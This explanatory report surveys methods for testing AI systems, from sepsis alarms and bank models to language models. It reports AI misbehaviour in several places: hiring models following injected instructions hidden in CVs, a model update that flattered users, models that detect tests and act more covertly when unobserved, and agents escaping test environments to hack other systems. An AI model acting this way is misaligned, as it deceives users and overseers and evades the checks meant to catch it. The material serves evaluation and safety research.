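The system clearly outperformed these doctors at this task, but the size of the lead depends on the test's rules. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the physicians' accuracy without references as 22%, so allowing textbooks and internet searches raised it by more than half. The report also relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team.

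EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. In a simulation, patients don't forget symptoms, laboratories don't lose samples, and no other patients are waiting. On a ward, a correct diagnosis helps only if a doctor believes it and acts on it in time. Microsoft can't find out whether doctors will do this by adding more simulated cases, and it has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

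Simulation gives stronger evidence when engineers have checked the simulator against reality. A carmaker can run the same braking manoeuvre on a test track and in software, and compare the stopping distances. It is much harder to check whether a simulation correctly predicts how a nurse will respond to an alarm after answering 12 false ones that night.

### Red-teaming

The first three methods mostly cover situations that the testers anticipated. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail in any way they can, as a fraudster or an impatient employee might. They may try to get another claimant's records out of a benefits chatbot, or look for a sticker that makes a car misread a road sign.

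Roy and colleagues tested whether their hiring models would follow requests from a user with no authority to change the hiring rules. The user asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. With only the hiring rule in their instructions, the models complied 65% of the time. Instructions about who could change the rule cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text to distinguish it from the employer's instructions cut it to about 1%. Because a system that refused everybody would have passed this test, the researchers also sent requests from users who did have authority, and three of the four models complied every time.

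They then hid instructions inside the CVs. Without protection, three of the four models often followed them. Warning the model and marking the CV's text made this much less common in two of the three, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the instructions. A safeguard that works in one product may therefore fail in another.

The model's written reasons were least reliable when such manipulation succeeded, which is when a recruiter would most need them to detect it. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the justification contained a new problem, such as a claim that the candidate met a requirement that the CV didn't support. New problems appeared in only eight of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

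These attacks were fixed in advance, but a determined attacker would change tactics after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used attacks that adapted in this way against 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for the majority.

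A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one proves little without details of the attempt. "Our red team found no serious problems" could describe two people working for an afternoon or fifty specialists with access to the model's internals for a month. Red-teaming also doesn't give a failure rate for normal use, because the testers pick the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Its findings are best used to fix the system and to add new cases to the stress tests, so that the same weakness doesn't return with the next update.

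### Whether the tested version is the one people use

A provider may offer the same model through a public chatbot and through an interface for software developers. The chatbot can have instructions, web search and filters that the developer interface lacks, so test results from one may not apply to the other.

A test of seven AI services led to a dispute over testing conditions before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's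 safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an article for the US broadcaster NPR. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web version.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta raised the same objection in 2024, when it called a similar voting test "meaningless". Meta said that its public chatbot mostly directed people to official sources. That is a good answer for the chatbot's users, but a town hall may build its own voter help line through the developer interface, and in that case the test's results are the relevant ones.

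Testers can settle arguments over whether two versions of a model perform differently by putting the same questions to both on the same day, which is fairly cheap. They should also record the settings, because these can change the results considerably. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon met their strict standard for 80.5% of groups at high reasoning effort, meaning that it generated a lot of intermediate text before answering, and for 63.1% at low effort. On questions involving mathematics and step-by-step procedures, the figure fell from 97.5% at high effort to 55.1% at low effort. A deployer that tests at high effort and later switches to low effort to save money has not tested the configuration it is using.

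### Harms that nobody tested for

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and released it on 25 April 2025. Within days, users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the update also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

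Developers train such models partly by rewarding answers that score well on certain measures. OpenAI attributed the problem to a new reward in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had limited flattery. The company said the update did well on its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update because the other results were good.

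The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the problem. It measured whether people liked the answers, which the training had also rewarded, and people often like flattery. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but would not have helped detect the problem. OpenAI later said it would block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even without exact measurements of them.

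In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in testing across the industry. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail of the reporting on each of seven kinds of social impact from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

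Developers discussed the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content in only 8% of their release reports. Reporting on environmental impact and bias has declined. Offensive and otherwise sensitive content got the most attention, and developers said in interviews that companies worry about it because it can damage their reputation. One developer said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

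The gap between developers and outsiders is probably smaller than the scores suggest. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each topic, and a study of bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. They also measured what developers reported, and some developers may have done tests they didn't publish. A deployer can't use unpublished tests, though, so its position is much the same as if the tests had never been done. Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a model for bias themselves, but only the developer knows how much energy training used or what it paid its moderators.

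One remedy is to decide what matters in a particular workplace before choosing tests. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a process for this in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. A team interviews the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by its decisions, and restates their concerns in observable terms. The team also records which concerns it can assess by testing the model's outputs and which require observing the system in use.

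Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs in its control rooms. The first column of the table paraphrases four of the concerns in the example. The other columns show how the operator might divide the evidence.

| Concern | Evidence from a laboratory | Evidence from actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create extra work? | Time needed to rank 200 applications | Time staff spend checking and redoing the ranking |
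| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | How often it ranks a weak applicant first | How often staff notice, in the first month and a year later |
| Does it shift liability to front-line workers? | None | Whom managers blame for a bad appointment |
| Who benefits, and who bears new risks? | Whether equally qualified groups get equal scores | Who gets interviews and jobs |

Most vendors would offer only the kind of evidence in the middle column. The process resembles the first steps of a paper risk assessment, with more attention to measurement. Using it would probably have led the rail operator to ask about over-reliance. But Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process without testing it, so it is unknown whether organisations that use it choose better tests.

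### Models that can recognise a test

Laboratory results are useful only if a system behaves the same way outside the laboratory. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Language models can also detect signs of a test, without being programmed to do so. For example, a test question may be unusually tidy, or a fictional company's files may contain an implausibly convenient secret.

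*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. These models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

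Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Special training cut the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned the possibility of a test more often in its written reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited this reasoning to state that the situation was a test, and more common when they removed such statements. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests and might not carry over to real use.

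Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, states that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

These experiments used invented situations, and they don't show how often a model behaves worse in ordinary use than in testing. They do weaken the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests that are obviously tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of misbehaviour in such tests, but the rate elsewhere could be higher. The problem mainly concerns language models and the agents built on them. The pulse and temperature readings used to compute a sepsis score contain far less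 information that could distinguish a test from live use, unless the test data differ from live data in some regular way.

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. To address this, testers can build cases from real requests, with personal details removed, and check the model's reasoning for mentions of a test. A trial on live cases avoids much of this problem because the inputs are real.

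### Government tests before release

Governments have begun to test the most capable models themselves. They are mainly concerned that somebody could misuse a model, for example to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. In 2024, the British and American government institutes for AI safety jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American testers got past them in most cases using publicly known methods.

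US testing became more forceful in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to the news site The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

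Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers.

Government testers can use classified knowledge that a company lacks, and they don't profit from the release. But their results are of little use to a hospital or a bank, because a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still misread a blood test, and 30 days is too short to study how every industry will use it. The deployer has to test its own use, whatever a government has concluded about the model.

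### When the test itself causes harm

Testing a chatbot in a laboratory is usually safe because it only produces text. An AI agent can also run programs, open files and send messages, and a realistic test has to let it do some of this. In a test of hacking ability, the agent has to try to break into something, so testers give it an isolated set of computers. Any mistake in the isolation can expose other people's systems.

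In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Separately, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

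A dangerous test needs its own risk assessment before it starts, one that lists what the agent could reach and names a person who can stop it. If the agent is isolated for safety, testers can't see how it would behave with an internet connection, and it may more easily recognise an artificial environment as a test. Testers can reduce these problems by building convincing copies of websites and networks, but good copies are expensive.

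By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Whether the AI Act covers the incidents is disputed. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' tests beyond the Commission's reach. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer is plainly acting outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned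 pilot better than an unplanned break-in. The exemption would be harder to claim for a model that was already on the market when the test took place. Even where the exemption applies, the Act requires the testing to comply with other EU law.

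## Tests on past records

In retrospective validation, testers run a system on past cases and compare its outputs with what happened. A hospital can test a sepsis alarm on its own records of thousands of past patients, including those who developed sepsis, so it doesn't have to invent cases. This puts nobody at risk, and a few weeks of work can cover a year of patients. The cases should come from the place where the organisation will use the system, and the supplier should never have seen them.

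Testers also have to reconstruct which data the system would have had at each moment. A nurse may take a blood sample at 8:00, the laboratory may report on it at 11:00, and the record may list the result under 8:00. If the testers give the alarm that result at 8:00, it will have the result three hours earlier than it would on a ward. They should include every patient from the chosen period, even those with gaps in their records, and choose a threshold and a definition of sepsis before they look at any of the alarm's results.

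### Measures of performance

The counts in this table come from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, where researchers tested a sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient record software.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

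Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases the system catches, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. The false alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert, here 6,128 of 35,903, or 17%. Nurses will care more about the share of alerts that are correct, which is 843 of 6,971, or 12%.

All three figures change with the threshold. Discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to patients who develop sepsis than to those who don't, does not depend on the threshold. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 9, 6 and 3, and four without it score 7, 4, 2 and 1. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in nine of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

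Calibration is how closely predicted frequencies match actual ones. If a lender's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, it predicts 20 defaults. If 40 borrowers default, the model is badly calibrated. It could still have an excellent AUC, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, and halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But a lender that set its interest rates by those scores would lose money.

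### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic's model when the Michigan researchers published their test in 2021. Epic had built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The researchers examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults who stayed at the hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found sepsis in 7% of the stays.

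The AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With so many stays, the margin of error was only 0.01 either way, so chance can't explain the gap. The alarm missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, yet it went off in 18% of all stays. Even if staff had responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. The alarm did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

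Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would notice, and when. Singh thought the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not consider Epic's analysis wrong.

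Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUC. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Those patients would have benefited only if staff still took alerts seriously after dozens of unhelpful ones.

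A later study at the same hospital showed how much depends on timing. It covered 77,000 adults, and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results for the same model:

| Scores included in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

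The researchers suspect that the model picked up signs that doctors already suspected the illness, such as test orders and treatments. The earlier STPA example had a similar hazard, an alarm that stayed silent until someone ordered blood tests. A hospital that tested the model on whole stays would have seen an AUC of 0.87 and bought an alarm that was barely better than chance when doctors most needed it.

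The model's results also varied across nine hospitals. They were worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses in the same patient were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, using scores saved while the alarm was in use.

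| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUC was about as high as Epic had reported. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. But the right threshold differed so much between sites that Michigan would catch well under 60% of cases if it used Emory's.

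The last column of the table concerns sepsis patients the researchers left out. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

The alarm may also have influenced the outcomes used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, among other criteria, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that switching versions had little effect on how many patients were counted. But the old version had already been sending alerts, so the comparison can't rule out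 an effect that both versions shared.

Two ways of counting can give very different results for the same patients and the same scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method, which takes one score per patient, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

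The usual method makes the model look better because it uses knowledge of the future. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores any earlier false alarms. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it also depends on the analysts' choices. Wong and colleagues also assessed each score separately, over periods of four and 12 hours, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86. They used versions adjusted to each site, unlike the Boston hospitals. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of alerts per shift and the share that are correct, as well as the AUC.

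None of these studies measured whether the alarm saved lives. Old records show only what happened to patients under the care they received, so they can't show what staff would have done with a different warning.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

If testing on patients or their records catches faults, devices that skipped it should be recalled more often after they go on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern among 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance.

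Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Those companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. Alternatively, listed companies may sell more units, so more users could notice a fault. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for the number of units in use. If widely sold devices were less likely to have a published validation, their sales could explain part of the link. Some makers may have done tests that the FDA's public summaries left out. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

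A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. At any given time after authorisation, devices with missing information on clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to face a recall as those with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with a large increase in risk, no increase or a small decrease. Both studies used FDA records up to 2024 and must have covered many of the same devices, so they are not independent evidence. Together they give some reason to suspect that unvalidated devices fail more often, but they do not establish that validation would have prevented the recalls.

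### What US device rules require before sale

Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and Lee and colleagues note that this does not require a prospective test on people. According to FDA draft guidance reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and meets certain other conditions.

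The FDA requires full approval only for the highest risk class of devices. For a new kind of device with a moderate risk, it can set "special controls", which later products of the same kind must also meet. It published two orders setting such controls on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One covers software that analyses images from a swallowed camera, and its controls address risks such as false positives and algorithm failure.

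The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes the validation the agency would like to see but is not binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber, and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority half of its agenda.

Makers can also submit a plan to have some future updates approved in advance. The plan must include performance requirements for the changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This partly addresses the problem that a retrained model has no test record of its own, because the maker commits to a test before knowing the result. For devices that use generative AI, the FDA has so far issued only a discussion paper, in August 2026.

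Most questions about benefit remain unanswered after these procedures. Only three of more than 1,300 FDA-cleared AI devices had been evaluated for their effect on patient outcomes, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026).

### How banks validate their models

Banks have tested models on past records for longer. For 15 years, the main US text was SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC (2011) told banks to compare a model's forecasts with what happened and with other models' forecasts, and also requested an independent review.

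Comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes is called backtesting when the outcomes come from a period not used to build the model. Suppose a bank builds a model on loans from 2018 to 2022 and tests it on 10,000 loans from 2023. The model predicts 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance variation would usually leave the number between about 267 and 333, so 390 actual defaults would need an explanation. The guidance did not accept a random sample of the 2018 to 2022 loans as a substitute. Those borrowers faced the same economy as the borrowers in the training data, so the test could not show how accurate the model would be in a different one.

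Comparing a model with another one helps to explain a bad result. If the bank's old scorecard predicted 380 defaults for the same loans, the new model probably has a flaw. If the scorecard also predicted 300, something may have changed that neither model takes into account, such as a rise in unemployment. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because both may share a mistaken assumption.

The same guidance told banks to track cases in which staff overruled a model. If the staff's decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision. For a purchased model whose code is secret, a bank was to rely more on testing how the model responds to changed inputs, comparing it with other models and checking its forecasts against the bank's own results.

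On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps independent challenge and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but mentions backtesting only as one option and drops the detailed advice on analysing overrides. The regulators still expect validation before first use in most cases, though a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, with suitable controls and extra attention to the model's limitations. They also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

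The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank has less specific guidance for testing a language model that assesses loan applications than for testing a conventional scorecard. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

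### Why the best of many backtests looks good

Repeated testing can make a mediocre system look good. This is a particular danger with trading strategies, because a computer can try thousands of them on the same price history. Suppose none of the strategies has any skill, so each has a true average return of zero, and each one's yearly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Over a five-year backtest, the average yearly return then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points (10 ÷ √5) from luck alone. The table shows what happens when a firm tries several independent strategies and keeps the best.

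| Strategies tried | Average yearly return expected from the best one | Chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 40% |
| 100 | 11.2% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 14.5% | Almost 100% |

The best of 100 worthless strategies looks like an excellent investment on past records, but its expected return next year is still zero. The firm should log every strategy it tries, so that it can require a higher return as the number grows. To keep the chance of accepting any worthless strategy at 5% across 100 strategies, the firm would have to require an average return of about 14.7% a year, compared with 7.4% if it tried only one.

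The firm could also set aside the latest year of prices and test only the winning strategy on it. This removes the selection effect, but luck alone can move a single year's return by 10 percentage points, so a strategy would need to earn more than 16% to pass. A backtest also does not check whether the live software places its orders correctly. Incorrect orders are a cause of trading losses, discussed in the section on investigations.

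### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Every method so far works only if the records contain the right answer. But when a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Suppose a bank approved 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of those approved (5%) defaulted. A new model would also approve 6,000 applicants, including 1,000 whom the bank refused. Of the 5,000 whom both would approve, 200 defaulted. If the other 1,000 had all repaid, the new model's default rate would be 3.3%, and if they had all defaulted, it would be 20%. The new model is better than the old rules only if fewer than 100 of those 1,000 would have defaulted, and the bank's records don't show how many would have.

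Unfair refusals are harder still to count. The new model would turn down 1,000 people whom the bank approved, and 900 of them repaid, so those 900 refusals can be counted as mistakes. But the test can't count mistakes among the 3,000 applicants whom both the bank and the model refused. If the old rules wrongly excluded a group of people and the new model does the same, the test will not reveal it.

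Some lenders look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, but people who found a loan elsewhere may differ from those who didn't. A more reliable method is to lend small amounts to a random sample of applicants the old rules would refuse. If the bank lent to 300 of the 1,000 and 30 defaulted, the default rate for the whole group would probably be between 7% and 14%. The bank would lose money on those 30 loans, and the borrowers would have debts they could not repay.

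Fraud records have a similar gap, because an office finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. Suppose investigators check the 500 most suspicious of 10,000 benefit claims and find 50 frauds. A new model flags 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity appears to be 80%. But if 1% of the unchecked claims are also fraudulent, the records miss another 95 frauds. If the model flags 10 of those, its true sensitivity is 50 out of 145, or 34%.

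### Biased labels in the test

A label is the answer recorded for a past case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". A model trained on biased labels learns the bias, and a test that uses the same labels counts the model's biased answers as correct.

Suppose two districts each have 5,000 benefit claimants, 100 of whom commit fraud. Investigators check a random 20% of claimants in the first district and 5% in the second, so they find 20 frauds in the first and five in the second. The office records everyone else as honest. Fraud then appears four times as common in the first district, although the true rates are the same.

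A model that uses only a claimant's district, and gives everyone in the first district the higher score, has an AUC of 0.65 on these records, slightly better than the Michigan researchers found for Epic's first sepsis model. With the true labels, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. If its risk estimates are 0.4% for the first district and 0.1% for the second, it will also appear perfectly calibrated. A fair model that gives both districts the same risk will look worse on both measures. Testing on more of the office's records makes these results more precise but doesn't correct them.

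The sepsis studies have a milder form of this problem. Wong and colleagues point out that their definition of sepsis leaves out patients who had it but were never treated. The study would count a correct alert for such a patient as a false alarm, even though these patients most needed the alert. In hiring, an employer may test a model against managers' past ratings of staff. If the managers underrated women, a model that also underrates them will seem accurate.

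Testers can fix this by collecting some labels that do not depend on the old decisions. Doctors can review a random sample of patient files without seeing the alarm's score. A benefits office can check claimants at random, at the same rate everywhere, or run a live pilot, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. In the example above, checking 1,000 random claimants per district would find about 20 frauds in each.

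## Trials in live use before full release

To find out how nurses respond to a sepsis alarm, a hospital has to use it on its wards, where a mistake could hurt someone. The hospital can limit the danger by introducing the alarm in stages and moving to the next stage only when the results are good enough.

| Stage | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The alarm scores current patients, but staff don't see the scores | Whether it works on live data, and how many alerts a shift would bring |
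| Small pilot | Nurses on one ward receive alerts and keep up their usual checks | How staff react, and whether the alerts fit into their work |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which wards get the alarm | Whether patients do better because of it |
| Staged expansion | More wards get the alarm, a few at a time, under rules for stopping | Whether it still works in new places, and which rare failures occur |

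### What each stage can establish

In a silent trial, the alarm runs on live data, including frozen feeds and late laboratory results that may not appear in a tidy set of past records. Staff don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't affect the diagnoses used to judge the alarm, as Epic's alerts may have done. A hospital that sees 50 sepsis cases a month would have 100 cases after two months. If the alarm caught 80 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%.

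Withholding the alarm's alerts becomes harder to justify as evidence builds that they are reliable. If the alarm flags a patient whom nobody is treating, researchers have little reason to trust it on the first day but much more after two months of good results. They should therefore decide in advance when the trial will end and whether anyone will look at extreme scores before then.

A pilot reveals practical problems, such as nurses muting their phones at night. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) argues that a pilot's flexibility is an advantage, because the team can fix problems as they appear, but that a pilot usually can't establish whether a system improves outcomes. On a ward with ten sepsis cases a month, one death changes the month's death rate by ten percentage points.

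A randomised trial can measure the effect on outcomes, because random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from the alarm. Wilder and Zhou recommend that researchers publish their plan beforehand, check that the trial is large enough, and explain why the outcome they measure matters to the people involved. For example, the number of alerts that nurses open is easy to record but is weak evidence about survival. Suppose 20% of sepsis patients die and the alarm would reduce this to 18%. Researchers would need about 6,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 120,000 patients in each group if 5% of patients develop sepsis. The trial would have to be larger still if researchers randomised whole wards instead of individual patients. But randomising individual patients could blur the comparison, since the same nurses would care for both groups.

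Many organisations compare results before and after launch instead. This is cheaper, but the results are easy to misread. If sepsis deaths were already falling by 5% a year and fell by only 3% in the year after launch, the alarm may have made things slightly worse.

The hospital needs to set a rule for stopping the expansion before it has results, because it may explain bad ones away. Suppose 10% of sepsis patients received antibiotics late before the alarm was introduced, and the next stage will include 200 sepsis patients. About 20 late treatments would be normal, so the hospital decides to stop if the count reaches 30. If the alarm has no effect on delays, the chance of stopping needlessly is about 2%. If nurses start to take the absence of an alarm as reassurance and the rate of late treatment rises to 17.5%, the chance of stopping is 85%.

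### The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard screening. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

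The table combines screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the latest result on missed cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that was diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

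| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
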